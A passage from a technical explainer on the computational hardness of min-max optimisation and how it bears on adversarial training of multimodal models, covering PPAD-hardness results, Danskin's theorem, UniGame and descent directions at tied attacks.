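| Alternately negative steps | 0.007 |

All these guarantees assume a convex-concave loss. Without that assumption, even a method that can evaluate the loss and its gradient at any point may need an impractical number of steps.

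### Hard problems that always have a solution

The theorems below concern approximate stationary points. For a tolerance $\varepsilon$, such a point is a pair $(x,y)$ with

$$-\nabla_x f(x,y)^\top(x'-x)\le\varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad \nabla_y f(x,y)^\top(y'-y)\le\varepsilon$$

for every allowed $x'$ and $y'$. Local saddle points and local minimax points of a smooth loss are all stationary, so a method that reliably finds one of those also finds a stationary point.

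NP-hardness does not fit this problem, because the difficulty of NP-hard problems often lies in deciding whether a solution exists, and a stationary point always exists. Computer scientists instead use a class called PPAD, whose problems are like searching a building with $2^n$ rooms. Each room has at most one door in and one door out, and a short program lists the neighbours of any room. One known room has a way out but no way in. The corridor that starts there cannot branch or loop back on itself, and the building is finite, so the corridor must end somewhere. The task is to find that end, or an end of any other corridor. Walking along the corridor always works, but with $n=300$ the walk may pass through more rooms than there are atoms in the observable universe.

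PPAD contains every problem that can be translated efficiently into this one. A problem is PPAD-hard if every problem in PPAD translates efficiently into it, and PPAD-complete if it also belongs to PPAD. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a general two-player game is PPAD-complete, and so is finding a fixed point of a continuous map from a cube to itself. No known algorithm solves any PPAD-complete problem in polynomial time, which means time that grows at most as a power of the input size, and an algorithm that did so for one would give polynomial-time algorithms for all of them.

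### Constraints that tie the players together

*The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) gave the first result of this kind for min-max problems. Linear constraints confine the pair $(x,y)$ to a polytope inside the unit cube, so one player's choices may depend on the other's. The problem is to find a pair at which neither player can gain $\varepsilon$ by a feasible move of length at most $\delta$. Let $L$ bound how fast the gradient changes. For $\delta$ from $\sqrt{\varepsilon/L}$ up to $\sqrt{2\varepsilon/L}$, this problem is PPAD-complete, even if $1/\varepsilon$ and $L$ grow only polynomially with the number of variables. With $L=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, these are moves of 0.1 to 0.14. If the players may move across the whole set, a solution need not exist, and deciding whether one does is NP-hard.

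The proof starts from a map $M$ whose fixed points are hard to find. With one variable per player, the underlying idea is the loss

$$f(x,y) = (x-M(x))(x-y).$$

Its slope in $y$ is $-(x-M(x))$, and its slope in $x$ is $(x-M(x)) + (1-M'(x))(x-y)$. If the constraints keep $x$ and $y$ close together, the last term is negligible. Both players then respond only to $x-M(x)$, and a stationary point is close to a fixed point of $M$. Without the constraints, $y$ can reach the edge of its range, where the last term may cancel $x-M(x)$ at a point far from any fixed point.

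Daskalakis and colleagues also explain why minimisation avoids this difficulty. If both players minimise the same loss, the loss falls all along a path on which one player or the other always improves, so its value at any point shows roughly how far along the path that point lies. If the players are opposed, the loss falls when one improves and rises when the other does, so the same few values can repeat for ever. The path can even close into a loop, as it does for $xy$.

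Adversarial training doesn't have linked constraints, because the allowed perturbations don't depend on the weights. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) shows that when the players have different linked constraints, the problem is PPAD-hard even for a bilinear loss. With independent constraints, a bilinear game is convex-concave and easy to solve.

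### Independent constraints

Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2025) took a step towards the independent case in *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games*. They considered games in which swapping the players only flips the sign of the loss, and proved that finding a stationary point with $x=y$ is PPAD-complete, even if the loss is quadratic. If both players start such a game at the same position, gradient descent-ascent keeps them together, so it can only find stationary points with $x=y$. The result therefore rules out fast convergence for a large family of methods unless PPAD problems are easy, but it left open whether a less symmetric method could do better.

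*The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, 2026) settled the general question, which was still open in February 2026. In its setting, each player chooses a point in the cube $[0,1]^d$ independently of the other, and the input is a pair of circuits that compute a smooth loss and its gradient. Finding an $\varepsilon$-approximate stationary point is PPAD-hard, so no algorithm can find one in time polynomial in the size of the input and $1/\varepsilon$ unless every problem in PPAD has a polynomial-time algorithm.

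Bernasconi and Castiglioni could not make one player copy the other, as proofs for general two-player games do. In a zero-sum game, a payoff that rewards $y$ for staying near $x$ penalizes $x$ for staying near $y$, so $x$ moves away. They instead store information in the distance between the players. For each wire in a logic circuit, the loss contains a block of variables for each player, and the wire carries a 1 if the two blocks are far apart and a 0 if they are close. Solving this type of circuit, which contains feedback loops, is PPAD-hard. At a stationary point, either every gate works and the positions encode a solution of the circuit, or some gate fails. A gate can fail only if its two blocks are close together when they should be far apart, and in that position the old construction applies. The blocks then encode the solution of a different PPAD-hard problem, which they built into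 the gate.

The remaining obstacle is that each gate also receives an unwanted push from the gates it feeds. Bernasconi and Castiglioni make $n$ copies of each block and give each copy a different estimate of the size of this push. In copies with a bad estimate, the players end up close together, at a distance of roughly one over the estimate's error. These distances add up to only about $\log n$, so the push is also of that order. The estimates cover a range that grows faster than $\log n$, so some copies must have a nearly correct estimate, and in those copies the push nearly cancels.

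### Counting evaluations

A PPAD-hardness result is conditional, since nobody has proved that PPAD problems lack fast algorithms. *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, May 2026) proves an unconditional bound by counting evaluations of the loss and its gradient instead of computing time. On the same domain, any algorithm that outputs an $\varepsilon$-approximate stationary point must, for some smooth losses, make exponentially many evaluations in $d$ (at least $2^{d^c}$ for some constant $c > 0$, possibly small), even when $1/\varepsilon$ is only polynomial in $d$. The bound holds no matter how much computation the algorithm does between evaluations.

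The circuits in the February proof don't give such a bound, because an algorithm that can read the circuit could work out the answer without any evaluations. Bernasconi and colleagues add one kind of gate whose behaviour an algorithm can learn only by testing it. A solution of the new circuit also solves a version of the fixed-point problem for which Hirsch, Papadimitriou and Vavasis proved an exponential bound in 1989.

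In ordinary optimisation, by contrast, with one player and a non-convex loss, projected gradient descent finds an $\varepsilon$-approximate stationary point in about $1/\varepsilon^2$ evaluations, or 10,000 for $\varepsilon=0.01$, up to a constant.

### Simple losses and few variables

The problem remains hard for simpler losses than the elaborate ones in these proofs. In June, Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* that it is PPAD-hard for quadratic losses on the cube, with a tolerance that shrinks only polynomially in $d$. This holds even if the quadratic contains no squares and each variable appears in at most three terms. *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (2026) independently reached a similar result for quadratics. The problem is easy for losses of degree 1, so hardness begins at degree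 2.

The proof replaces the circuit's gates with polynomials, using the players' choices to carry out the logic. Suppose the loss contains the term $z(3m-D)$, where the minimiser picks $z$ between 0 and 1 and $D$ is the squared distance between two blocks. The minimiser sets $z=1$ when $D$ exceeds $3m$ and $z=0$ when it is smaller, so $z$ acts as a threshold gate. Other terms that depend on $z$ get a much smaller coefficient so that they cannot disturb this choice. The resulting polynomials have degree 3. The proof then adds variables to replace each cubic term with a quadratic that has nearly the same slope, and copies variables to remove the squares.

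A quadratic without squares is linear in each variable separately. The loss $-(a+u)(b+v)$ from an earlier section has this form. It is not concave when the attacker perturbs images and text together, because it contains a product of two variables that belong to one player. The hard quadratics contain many such products in a carefully designed pattern, so the theorem does not imply that the small image-text game is hard.

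Both papers also apply their results to games between two teams, whose members share a payoff but choose separately. In a multimodal example, one team perturbs images and text while the other trains an image encoder and a text encoder. *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* shows that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete even with two players on each side. If the members of each team could randomise jointly, the game would become an ordinary two-player zero-sum game, which linear programming can solve in polynomial time when the payoff table is finite.

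In October, Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues (2026), in *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, cut the number of variables to one per player. They proved two statements about smooth losses on the unit square:

- Any deterministic algorithm that can only evaluate the loss and its gradient needs, in the worst case, at least on the order of $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ evaluations to find an $\varepsilon$-approximate fixed point of gradient descent-ascent.
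- If the algorithm receives a program that computes the loss, the problem is CLS-hard.

CLS is the subclass of PPAD problems in which some quantity improves along every path. Finding a stationary point in ordinary minimisation is in CLS, because the loss is such a quantity. The proof embeds the paths of a large graph in the square and constructs a loss for which gradient descent-ascent stops only where a path ends.

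This result concerns high precision. A grid search over the square finds an approximate stationary point in about $1/\varepsilon^2$ evaluations, which is feasible for a moderate tolerance. Unless CLS problems are easy, the result rules out an algorithm whose running time grows only with the number of digits of accuracy. Such an algorithm exists for minimising over one variable. Repeatedly halving the interval according to the sign of the slope reaches a tolerance of one in a million in about 20 evaluations, while the lower bound for the game is on the order of 1,000.

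### How much of this applies to adversarial training

These worst-case results prove that hard losses exist, and the known examples encode logic circuits. No one has shown that the loss of a trained image-text model resembles them. Gradient descent already works on networks for which no general theorem guarantees a good solution, and adversarial training could also work without such a guarantee.

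Adversarial training also doesn't look for quite the same thing. The theorems concern pairs that are stationary for both players. A trainer who uses PGD takes several steps on the attack for each step on the weights, and aims to lower the worst-case loss $\varphi$. If the inner maximisation were exact, this would be ordinary minimisation of $\varphi$, and a decreasing quantity would rule out cycles. In the game $xy$ with $y$ between $-1$ and $1$, the worst-case loss is $|x|$. A trainer who always faces the worst attack moves towards 0 by $\eta$ at every step and ends up within $\eta$ of it, where gradient descent-ascent would circle. (The linear classifier that cycled in an earlier section did so because the trainer, too, jumped all the way to its best reply.)

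Finding the worst attack on a general network is NP-hard, so this workaround works only as far as PGD succeeds on the networks people train in practice. Also, the weights with the lowest worst-case loss need not belong to a stationary pair, as in the game $0.2xy-\cos y$.

Because of the lower bounds, a proof that some training method finds a stationary point quickly must assume more than a smooth loss. Hu and Simchi-Levi, for example, prove that their method converges globally, with probability 1, to a calm local minimax point. They assume that at least one such point exists and that every stationary point is non-degenerate, which excludes flat cases where second derivatives are inconclusive. Convergence in the limit could still take an exponential number of steps.

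### Losses that are concave for the attacker

The best-understood tractable case is a loss that is concave in the attack for all weights but can depend on the weights in any way. The trainer can then compute the worst attack efficiently and find an approximate stationary point in a number of evaluations polynomial in $d$ and $1/\varepsilon$.

*Two-Timescale Gradient Descent Ascent Algorithms for Nonconvex Minimax Optimization* (2024) studies a simple method for such games, in which the two players use different step sizes. The game $-x^2+5xy-y^2$ from the previous section, whose best model is at the origin, illustrates why this helps. Give the trainer the step size $\alpha$ and the attacker $\beta$. One step multiplies the pair $(x,y)$ by

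$$\begin{pmatrix} 1+2\alpha & -5\alpha\\ 5\beta & 1-2\beta\end{pmatrix}.$$

With $\alpha=\beta=0.01$, the pair spirals outwards by about 0.1% per step. With $\alpha=0.01$ and $\beta=0.1$, it spirals inwards by about 8% per step. In the second case, the attacker adapts quickly enough that the trainer's updates depend on the positive curvature of the worst-case loss instead of the negative curvature for a fixed attack.

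A deep network's loss is not concave in the image perturbation, but an attack that randomises over a short list of texts fits this class for any network, because the expected loss is linear in the probabilities assigned to the texts.

### Losses without false summits

A weaker assumption allows many attacks to be optimal as long as gradient ascent cannot stall below the top. It goes back to Kurdyka and Łojasiewicz and is known as the KL condition. Write $\varphi(x)$ for the worst-case loss at weights $x$. The condition requires constants $C>0$ and $\theta$ between $1/2$ and 1 with

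$$C\,\big(\varphi(x)-f(x,y)\big)^\theta \;\le\; \text{the slope of } f(x,\cdot)\text{ at } y.$$

The further an attack falls short of the worst one, the steeper the way up must be. (At the edge of the allowed set, only slopes that lead somewhere feasible count.)

Requiring this for every attack rules out any flat spot below the maximum. Lu and Wang (2025), in *A first-order method for nonconvex-nonconcave minimax problems*, require it only for attacks already close to the worst one, meaning those that fall short of the maximum by at most $\gamma\,s(x)^\sigma$. Here $s(x)$ is the slope of the trainer's objective at weights $x$, and $\gamma$ and $\sigma$ are constants. The region where the condition must hold may therefore shrink as the trainer nears a stationary point.

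Their example is the loss

$$-(1-y^2)^2+x(1-y^2)^3+\tfrac12(x-1)^2-x,$$

with $x$ from 1 to 2 and $y$ from $-1$ to $1$. The worst attack is $y=0$. At $y=\pm1$ the loss is flat but falls short of the maximum by $x-1$, so the condition fails if it must hold for every attack. The slope of the trainer's objective is also $x-1$. A region that covers only shortfalls up to $(x-1)/2$ therefore leaves the flat points out, and inside it the condition holds.

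The method is close to adversarial training. With the weights fixed, it improves the previous attack by gradient steps, then updates the weights using the gradient at the new attack. With $\theta=1/2$ and $\sigma=1$, it needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ gradient evaluations, up to logarithmic factors, as in ordinary minimisation.

This works because the worst-case loss is smooth away from its stationary points. Lu and Wang prove that the loss has a gradient at every non-stationary point, and that every worst attack on the weights at that point gives that same gradient.

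Even that condition fails for the game $0.2xy-\cos y$. For a small positive $x$, the worst attack is near $y=\pi$. There is another local maximum near $y=-\pi$, where the slope in $y$ is zero but the loss is about $1.26x$ below its maximum. The slope of the worst-case loss stays near 0.63 however small $x$ is, so the region in which the condition must hold does not shrink, and for small enough $x$ it contains this second maximum. Adversarial training may often run into this problem, because once the trainer has weakened the strongest attack until another is equally strong, weakening it further doesn't help. A model is at such a tie when its image attack and text attack do equal damage but call for opposite changes to the weights.

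Lu and Wang (2025), in *A first-order method for constrained nonconvex-nonconcave minimax optimization*, extend the method to attackers with more complicated constraints. They also point out that the condition is hard to verify with one set of constants for all weights, which the convergence proof requires. For fixed weights, a very broad class of functions satisfies some version of the condition, but the constants may depend on the weights. No one has shown that a single set works for an image-text model.

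### Paying for concavity

A trainer can also change the game. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) drops the fixed budget and charges the attacker for distance. With half the squared distance as the charge, the attacker who starts from an input $x_0$ maximises

$$L(\theta,z)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\|z-x_0\|^2$$

over altered inputs $z$. If the gradient of $L$ with respect to $z$ changes at a rate of at most $\ell$, the loss curves upwards by at most $\ell$ in any direction. The charge curves downwards by $\gamma$. For $\gamma>\ell$ the total is strongly concave, so it has a single maximum, which gradient ascent finds quickly.

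A larger $\gamma$ means weaker attacks, so the method gives this guarantee only for moderate robustness. The kind of robustness also changes, because the penalty corresponds to a limit on how far the attacker moves the data distribution, measured as an average distance over examples, rather than a limit on the change to each example.

In multimodal models, the penalty has to outweigh the interaction between the modalities. Take the loss $-(a+u)(b+v)$, where the attacker adds $u$ to the image and $v$ to the text. Subtracting the penalty $\frac{\gamma}{2}(u^2+v^2)$ gives curvatures of $1-\gamma$ and $-1-\gamma$, so strong concavity requires $\gamma>1$. At $a=b=0$, the attacker's best choice is then to do nothing, whereas without the penalty a joint attack with a budget of 1 in each modality raises the loss from 0 to 1. The penalty makes the problem concave by eliminating the joint attack. For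 linear encoders, $\gamma$ has to exceed the largest singular value of the matrix that links the two modalities, so a model that ties images more tightly to text needs a larger penalty. The penalty does not help with edits to discrete text, because a set of words stays non-convex under any penalty.

### A multimodal model that plays against itself

*UniGame* (Su, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives a convergence result for a real multimodal system, so we can check these assumptions against that system. It starts from Janus-Pro-7B, a model that both answers questions about images and generates images. A small three-layer network, the perturber, shifts the model's internal representation of an image by a limited amount. The model's own image generator turns the result into a picture, and the perturber learns to produce pictures that lead the model to answer questions wrongly. A CLIP check removes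 pictures that no longer match the text. The hardest remaining pictures go into a store of up to 50, and the model trains on these together with clean examples.

Su and colleagues present their analysis as intuition about an idealised game. They assume compact, convex parameter sets, a Lipschitz loss, and an objective that is concave in the perturber's weights near the relevant stationary points. They conclude that both gradients are zero at some pair of parameters, and that gradient descent-ascent with small steps converges to the neighbourhood of such a pair. In their proof sketch, they argue that compactness guarantees a minimax solution "and hence a first-order stationary point".

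That inference does not hold. The loss $x-y^2$, with $x$ from 0 to 1 and $y$ from $-1$ to $1$, meets all the assumptions and is concave in $y$. Its minimax solution is $(0,0)$, but its slope in $x$ is 1 everywhere, so no point has a zero gradient in both variables. Daskalakis and colleagues prove that, in general, it is NP-hard even to decide whether a smooth function on a cube has a point with a nearly zero gradient.

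Under a weaker definition, a point at the edge counts as stationary if every improving move would leave the allowed range. This definition repairs the example but not the argument. The minimax solutions of $0.2xy-\cos y$ lie in the middle of the trainer's range and are still not stationary, although the loss is strongly concave near both attacks. Jin and colleagues prove that a minimax solution is a local minimax point, and therefore stationary, if the loss is strongly concave near every local maximum of the attack and every local maximum is also global. Su and colleagues assume nothing like the second condition. If the objective is smooth, their game does have a stationary point in the weaker sense, but this follows from Brouwer's theorem, which requires neither concavity nor a minimax solution. Their convergence claim is harder to justify, because the convergence results for nonconvex-concave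 games require concavity over the attacker's whole set.

Local concavity is doubtful for a perturber with several layers. Suppose the perturber has one weight in each of two layers, so the perturbation is $w_1w_2$, and the attacker's payoff is $-(w_1w_2-1)^2$. This payoff is concave in the perturbation but not in the weights. Every pair of weights with $w_1w_2=1$ is optimal, and near $(1,1)$ these pairs form a curve, which is not a convex set. The maximisers of a concave function always form a convex set, so the payoff is not concave in any neighbourhood of $(1,1)$. The same problem arises in any perturber with ReLU neurons, because scaling one layer up and the next down can leave the perturbation unchanged. UniGame penalises the squared size of the perturbation, but that penalty depends on the weights only through the perturbation, so the optimal weights in this example would still form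 a curve.

The training procedure also differs from the game in the proposition. The model learns from clean examples and stored images, so its updates do not follow the gradient of the objective that the perturber is increasing.

### What UniGame's training shows

Su and colleagues found that the model, which has far more trainable parameters than the perturber, dominated the game unless the perturber learned faster. They tried nine ratios of perturber to model learning rate, between about 25:1 and 800:1. The best was 250:1, with 0.005 for the perturber and 0.00002 for the model. Updating the perturber many times in a row led to oscillations, and a perturber that was too strong produced unrealistic pictures and reduced accuracy on clean data. This agrees with the two-timescale idea that the attacker should move faster. But the size of the ratio has little theoretical meaning, because AdamW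 rescales each parameter's gradient.

During training, the two sides took turns dominating the objective, which Su and colleagues call a stable tug-of-war. The same thing happens when players alternate gradient updates in the game $xy$: they circle the saddle point without getting closer. Alternating dominance is therefore evidence that training did not diverge, but not that it approached an equilibrium.

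The benchmark scores improved over both the original model and one fine-tuned without the game:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Janus-Pro | Fine-tuned | UniGame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | Questions about photographs | 78.2 | 79.5 | 83.4 |
| MMMU | College-level questions with images | 41.0 | 41.2 | 43.8 |
| POPE | Naming objects that are not there | 87.4 | 87.6 | 89.6 |
| NaturalBench | Natural photographs that confuse models | 73.8 | 73.9 | 78.6 |
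| AdVQA | Questions that people wrote to mislead models | 34.2 | 36.4 | 40.4 |
| GenEval | Generating images from text | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.82 |

None of these benchmarks runs an attack such as PGD against the finished model, so they do not measure the worst-case loss.

In an ablation on VQAv2, most of the improvement came from realistic, well-filtered training pictures. Adversarial perturbations of the internal representation alone, with no generated picture, gave 78.9%, compared with 79.5% for ordinary fine-tuning. Adding a similarity constraint and the store of hard examples raised this to 80.2%. Turning the perturbations into pictures gave 81.5% without any filter, and the full method reached 83.4%.

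Su and colleagues offer a second explanation that involves no equilibrium. To first order, the worst small perturbation raises the loss in proportion to the length of the loss gradient, so training against it makes the model's answers less sensitive to small changes. Even random noise had a slight effect of this kind. In a preliminary test, adding a little Gaussian noise to the image representation raised VQAv2 accuracy from 74.5% to 75.6%, but larger amounts lowered it.

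## Does training on the strongest attack found lower the worst-case loss?

Adversarial training avoids the hard search for a stationary pair by treating the problem as ordinary minimisation of the worst-case loss $\varphi$. This requires the gradient of $\varphi$, but trainers instead use the gradient of the loss at the one perturbation that PGD found, as if the worst attack did not change with the weights. A theorem from J. M. Danskin's 1960s work on max-min problems in weapons allocation shows when this shortcut is correct.

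### Danskin's theorem

For a single example, let $f(\theta,\delta)$ be the loss with weights $\theta$ under the attack $\delta$, so that $\varphi(\theta)=\max_{\delta\in S} f(\theta,\delta)$. The theorem has three conditions:

- The set $S$ of allowed attacks is compact.
- The loss is continuous, and for each fixed attack it is differentiable in the weights.
- The weight gradient $\nabla_\theta f$ is continuous in the weights and the attack together.

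Let $S^*(\theta)$ be the set of all worst attacks on the weights $\theta$. The slope of $\varphi$ in any direction $h$ is then

$$\varphi'(\theta;h) \;=\; \lim_{t\downarrow 0}\frac{\varphi(\theta+th)-\varphi(\theta)}{t} \;=\; \max_{\delta\in S^*(\theta)} h^\top\nabla_\theta f(\theta,\delta).$$

The loss need not be concave in the attack, and $S$ need not be convex, so a finite list of texts qualifies.

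The proof bounds the slope of $\varphi$ from both sides. If $\delta^*$ is any worst attack at $\theta$, the worst-case loss at $\theta+th$ is at least $f(\theta+th,\delta^*)$, so the slope is at least $h^\top\nabla_\theta f(\theta,\delta^*)$. For the upper bound, let $\delta_t$ be a worst attack at $\theta+th$. Moving from $\theta$ to $\theta+th$ raises the worst-case loss by at most $f(\theta+th,\delta_t)-f(\theta,\delta_t)$. By compactness, some sequence of these attacks converges as $t$ shrinks to 0, and by continuity its limit is a worst attack at $\theta$. The slope of $\varphi$ therefore cannot exceed the largest slope among the worst attacks at $\theta$.

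If there is only one worst attack $\delta^*$, the worst-case loss $\varphi$ has an ordinary gradient, equal to $\nabla_\theta f(\theta,\delta^*)$, so the shortcut of holding the attack fixed is exact. In the earlier game $-x^2+5xy-y^2$, the worst attack on $x=0.1$ is $y=0.25$. With $y$ fixed there, the slope in $x$ is $-0.2+1.25=1.05$. The worst-case loss is $\tfrac{21}{4}x^2$, and its slope at $x=0.1$ is also 1.05. The slopes match even though the worst attack changes with $x$, because a small change in $y$ barely changes the loss near its maximum over $y$.

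ReLU networks break the second condition, because their loss has kinks as a function of the weights. Mądry and colleagues argue that this does not matter in practice, since the kinks take up no volume and training will not land exactly on one. The 2023 paper *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* gives a version of the theorem that allows kinks, but only if they bend upwards like those of $|x|$. A ReLU neuron with a negative outgoing weight can produce kinks that bend downwards.

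### When two attacks are equally bad

Mądry and colleagues drew a stronger corollary from the theorem, that if $\bar\delta$ is any worst attack and $h=\nabla_\theta f(\theta,\bar\delta)$ is not zero, then a small enough step along $-h$ lowers the worst-case loss. They proved that the slope of $\varphi$ along $h$ is at least $\|h\|^2$, which is positive. If $\varphi$ were differentiable at $\theta$, its slope along $-h$ would then be negative. But $\varphi$ can have a kink where there are several worst attacks, and it can rise in both directions from there.

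*Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample to the corollary and shows that the step can raise the worst-case loss however small the learning rate. Cevher, a co-author, illustrates the error in the lecture course *Mathematics of Data* (2023) with the loss $x\delta$, where $\delta$ lies between $-1$ and $1$, so the worst-case loss is $|x|$. At $x=0$ every attack gives the worst-case loss, 0. If the trainer uses $\delta=1$, the gradient is 1, and a step against it raises the worst-case loss from 0 to the size of the step.

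In that game $x=0$ is already the best choice, so no step could have lowered the loss. The step can also fail when an improvement is available. Suppose a multimodal model has two weights, and its worst image attack and its worst text attack both give a loss of 1. The weight gradients are $(1,0)$ for the image attack and $(-1,1)$ for the text attack. A step of size $\eta$ against the image gradient moves the weights by $(-\eta,0)$. This lowers the loss under the image attack by $\eta$ but raises the loss under the text attack, and therefore the worst-case loss, by $\eta$. Stepping against the text gradient instead raises the loss under the image attack by $\eta$.

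Training on both attacks with equal weight does not help either. The average gradient is $(0,0.5)$, and a step against it leaves the loss under the image attack unchanged. A step against the shortest vector in the convex hull of the two gradients, which is the set of all their weighted averages, does help. With weight $\lambda$ on the image attack, the average is $(2\lambda-1,\,1-\lambda)$, and its squared length, $5\lambda^2-6\lambda+2$, is smallest at $\lambda=0.6$, which gives $(0.2,0.4)$. A step against that vector lowers both losses by $0.2\eta$.

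The minimax theorem explains why the shortest vector is the right one to move against. At a tie, the trainer chooses a direction of length at most 1, and the attacker chooses probabilities for the tied attacks. The payoff is the expected slope of the loss, which is linear in each player's choice, and both sets of choices are convex and compact. This small game therefore has a saddle point, even though the full training game may not. At the saddle point in the example, the attacker uses the image attack 60% of the time, and the trainer moves against $(0.2,0.4)$, which lowers both losses by about 0.45 per unit of distance.

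### Why training leads to ties

Training tends to produce ties between attacks because, as described in the previous section, the trainer weakens the strongest attack until another is equally strong. Two attacks seldom have exactly the same loss, but a step can also fail near a tie. If the image attack's loss is higher by 0.001 and the step size is 0.01, a step against the image gradient raises the worst-case loss by 0.009.

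Measurements on images suggest that near-ties are common. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around individual test images. The local maxima they found lay far apart, but their losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. A training step on the strongest attack fails to lower the worst-case loss only if the weight gradients at these maxima conflict, which the measurements do not show. Two attacks on the same image may well have similar weight gradients, in which case a step against one lowers the loss on both.

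A single bad step also need not ruin training. Continue the example with a step size of 0.1, treat both losses as linear in the weights, and train at each step on whichever attack is stronger:

| Step | Attack used | Loss under image attack | Loss under text attack | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | Image | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 2 | Text | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
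| 3 | Image | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | Text | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 5 | Image | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

After five steps, three on images and two on text, both losses have fallen by 0.1. Five steps against $(0.2,0.4)$ would have produced the same model. The worst-case loss goes up and down, but the trainer ends up using the two attacks in the right proportions. This depends on checking both attacks at every step. A trainer who only attacks images would lower the image loss to 0.5 in five steps and raise the text loss to 1.5.

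More generally, suppose the loss is convex in the weights for every fixed attack. Then a small enough step against the gradient at any worst attack brings the weights closer to the best weights, even if it raises the worst-case loss. Networks don't have convex losses, so for them this result is encouraging but not a guarantee.

### A method that uses several attacks

Latorre and colleagues turned the shortest-vector idea into a training method, Danskin's Descent Direction, or DDi. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, a 2024 paper that applied the method to text classifiers, sets out its steps:

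1. Attack the batch $M$ times, with a different starting point each time.
2. Compute the weight gradient for each of the $M$ attacked batches.
3. Find the weighted average of these gradients that has the smallest length.
4. Rescale that average to length 1 and step against it.

Let $v$ be the shortest weighted average of the $M$ gradients. Its inner product with each gradient is at least $\|v\|^2$, because otherwise shifting a little weight to that gradient would give a shorter vector. If $v$ is nonzero, a small step against it therefore lowers the loss on all $M$ attacked batches. If $v$ is zero, no direction lowers them all to first order. Neither result covers attacks that the $M$ searches missed. The method also compares whole batches, and if each of 128 examples has two tied attacks, there are $2^{128}$ possible attacked batches.

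The compute per update grows with $M$. With three searches of three PGD steps each, one update takes nine passes through the network to find the attacks and three more for the weight gradients. Ordinary adversarial training with three PGD steps takes four passes.

On CIFAR-10, Latorre and colleagues found that DDi improved robustness faster than PGD training early on, and was more stable, in networks with smooth activations and no batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's values using statistics of the batch. They found that PGD training still did better with the usual choices, ReLU and batch normalisation, and say that current theory cannot explain why. Cevher concedes that the lack of a descent guarantee does not seem to matter in practice.

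Text experiments show that such gains can arise because a model's extreme confidence hinders the attack. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* tests a language model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. Under PWWS, a synonym-substitution attack, a model from ordinary training was right 20.4% of the time and a DDi model 61.1%. But the DDi model gave nearly every answer with more than 99.9% confidence, so replacing a word hardly changed its probabilities and the attack had little to guide it. An attacker can undo this by rescaling the model's scores, which leaves its answers the same. After rescaling, the DDi model's accuracy under PWWS fell to 23.1%.

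The overconfidence came from step 4. Rescaling every gradient to length 1 made an ordinarily trained model just as overconfident, and DDi without the rescaling did not have the problem. The experiments also varied the number of attacks and the number of PGD steps:

| Attacks per batch | PGD steps per attack | Accuracy under PWWS | Accuracy once the attacker rescales the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
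| 3 | 3 | 61.1% | 23.1% |
| 3 | 5 | 55.5% | 31.1% |
| 3 | 7 | 40.1% | 31.2% |
| 5 | 5 | 50.6% | 28.1% |
| 5 | 7 | 31.7% | 29.9% |

Increasing the steps per attack from three to five helped, but using five attacks instead of three did not. PGD training with one five-step attack and the same gradient rescaling reached 25.2% in the corrected test, so using several attacks may have added a few points, but results varied by about as much between runs. For these models, searching harder for each attack seems to have mattered at least as much as combining attacks.

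### When the search misses the worst attack

Danskin's theorem concerns the true worst attacks, and PGD may find none of them. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* gives an example with a single ReLU neuron and one training example, whose input and target are both 0. The attacker can move the input to any $x'$ between $-1$ and $1$, and the loss is $\max(\theta x',0)^2$. At $\theta=1$ the worst attack is $x'=1$, with a loss of 1 and a weight gradient of 2, so the trainer should lower $\theta$. But $x'=0$ is also a stationary point for the attacker, and the loss and weight gradient there are both 0. If the search returns that point, training stops at $\theta=1$, although $\theta=0$ would make the worst-case loss zero.

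Every $x'$ below 0 has the same problem, because the neuron is off and the loss is flat. A search from one random starting point therefore fails half the time, but five such searches all fail only 3% of the time. Using a new random start at each update also keeps training going, at about half the speed.

The interaction between images and text can stall training in the same way. Adding a weight $\theta$ to the earlier example, in which only a joint attack works, gives the loss $-\theta uv$ for an image perturbation $u$ and a text perturbation $v$. At $\theta=1$, training on the joint attack $u=1$, $v=-1$ would lower $\theta$. Training on attacks that perturb one modality at a time leaves $\theta$ unchanged, because its gradient is 0 for every such attack.

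A gradient step on a poor attack can also raise the worst-case loss. In the game $0.2xy-\cos y$, the worst attack on $x=0.5$ is $y=3.24$, with a loss of 1.32. PGD started from a negative $y$ may stop at $y=-3.04$, where the loss is 0.69. A gradient descent step on $x$ at that attack, with a learning rate of 0.1, raises $x$ to 0.56 and the worst-case loss to 1.36.

Even an attack whose loss is very close to the maximum can give a misleading weight gradient. In the example with two tied attacks, the search could return the image attack when the text attack's loss is 0.001 higher, and the two weight gradients point in very different directions. If the loss curved downwards everywhere in the attack, an attack with nearly the maximum loss would be close to the worst one and have nearly the same weight gradient. The loss of a deep network does not have this property.

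### Catastrophic overfitting

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) attacks with a single step of size $\varepsilon$, so adversarial training with it takes much less computation. It finds nearly the worst attack if the loss is close to linear within the budget. But training only has to make this one step harmless, which can happen by curving the loss surface without making the network robust.

A one-dimensional example shows how. Let $\delta$ lie between $-1$ and $1$, and let the margin, the highest wrong score minus the right one, be

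$$m(\theta,\delta) = -0.6 + (1+\theta)\,\delta - 2\theta\,\delta^2,$$

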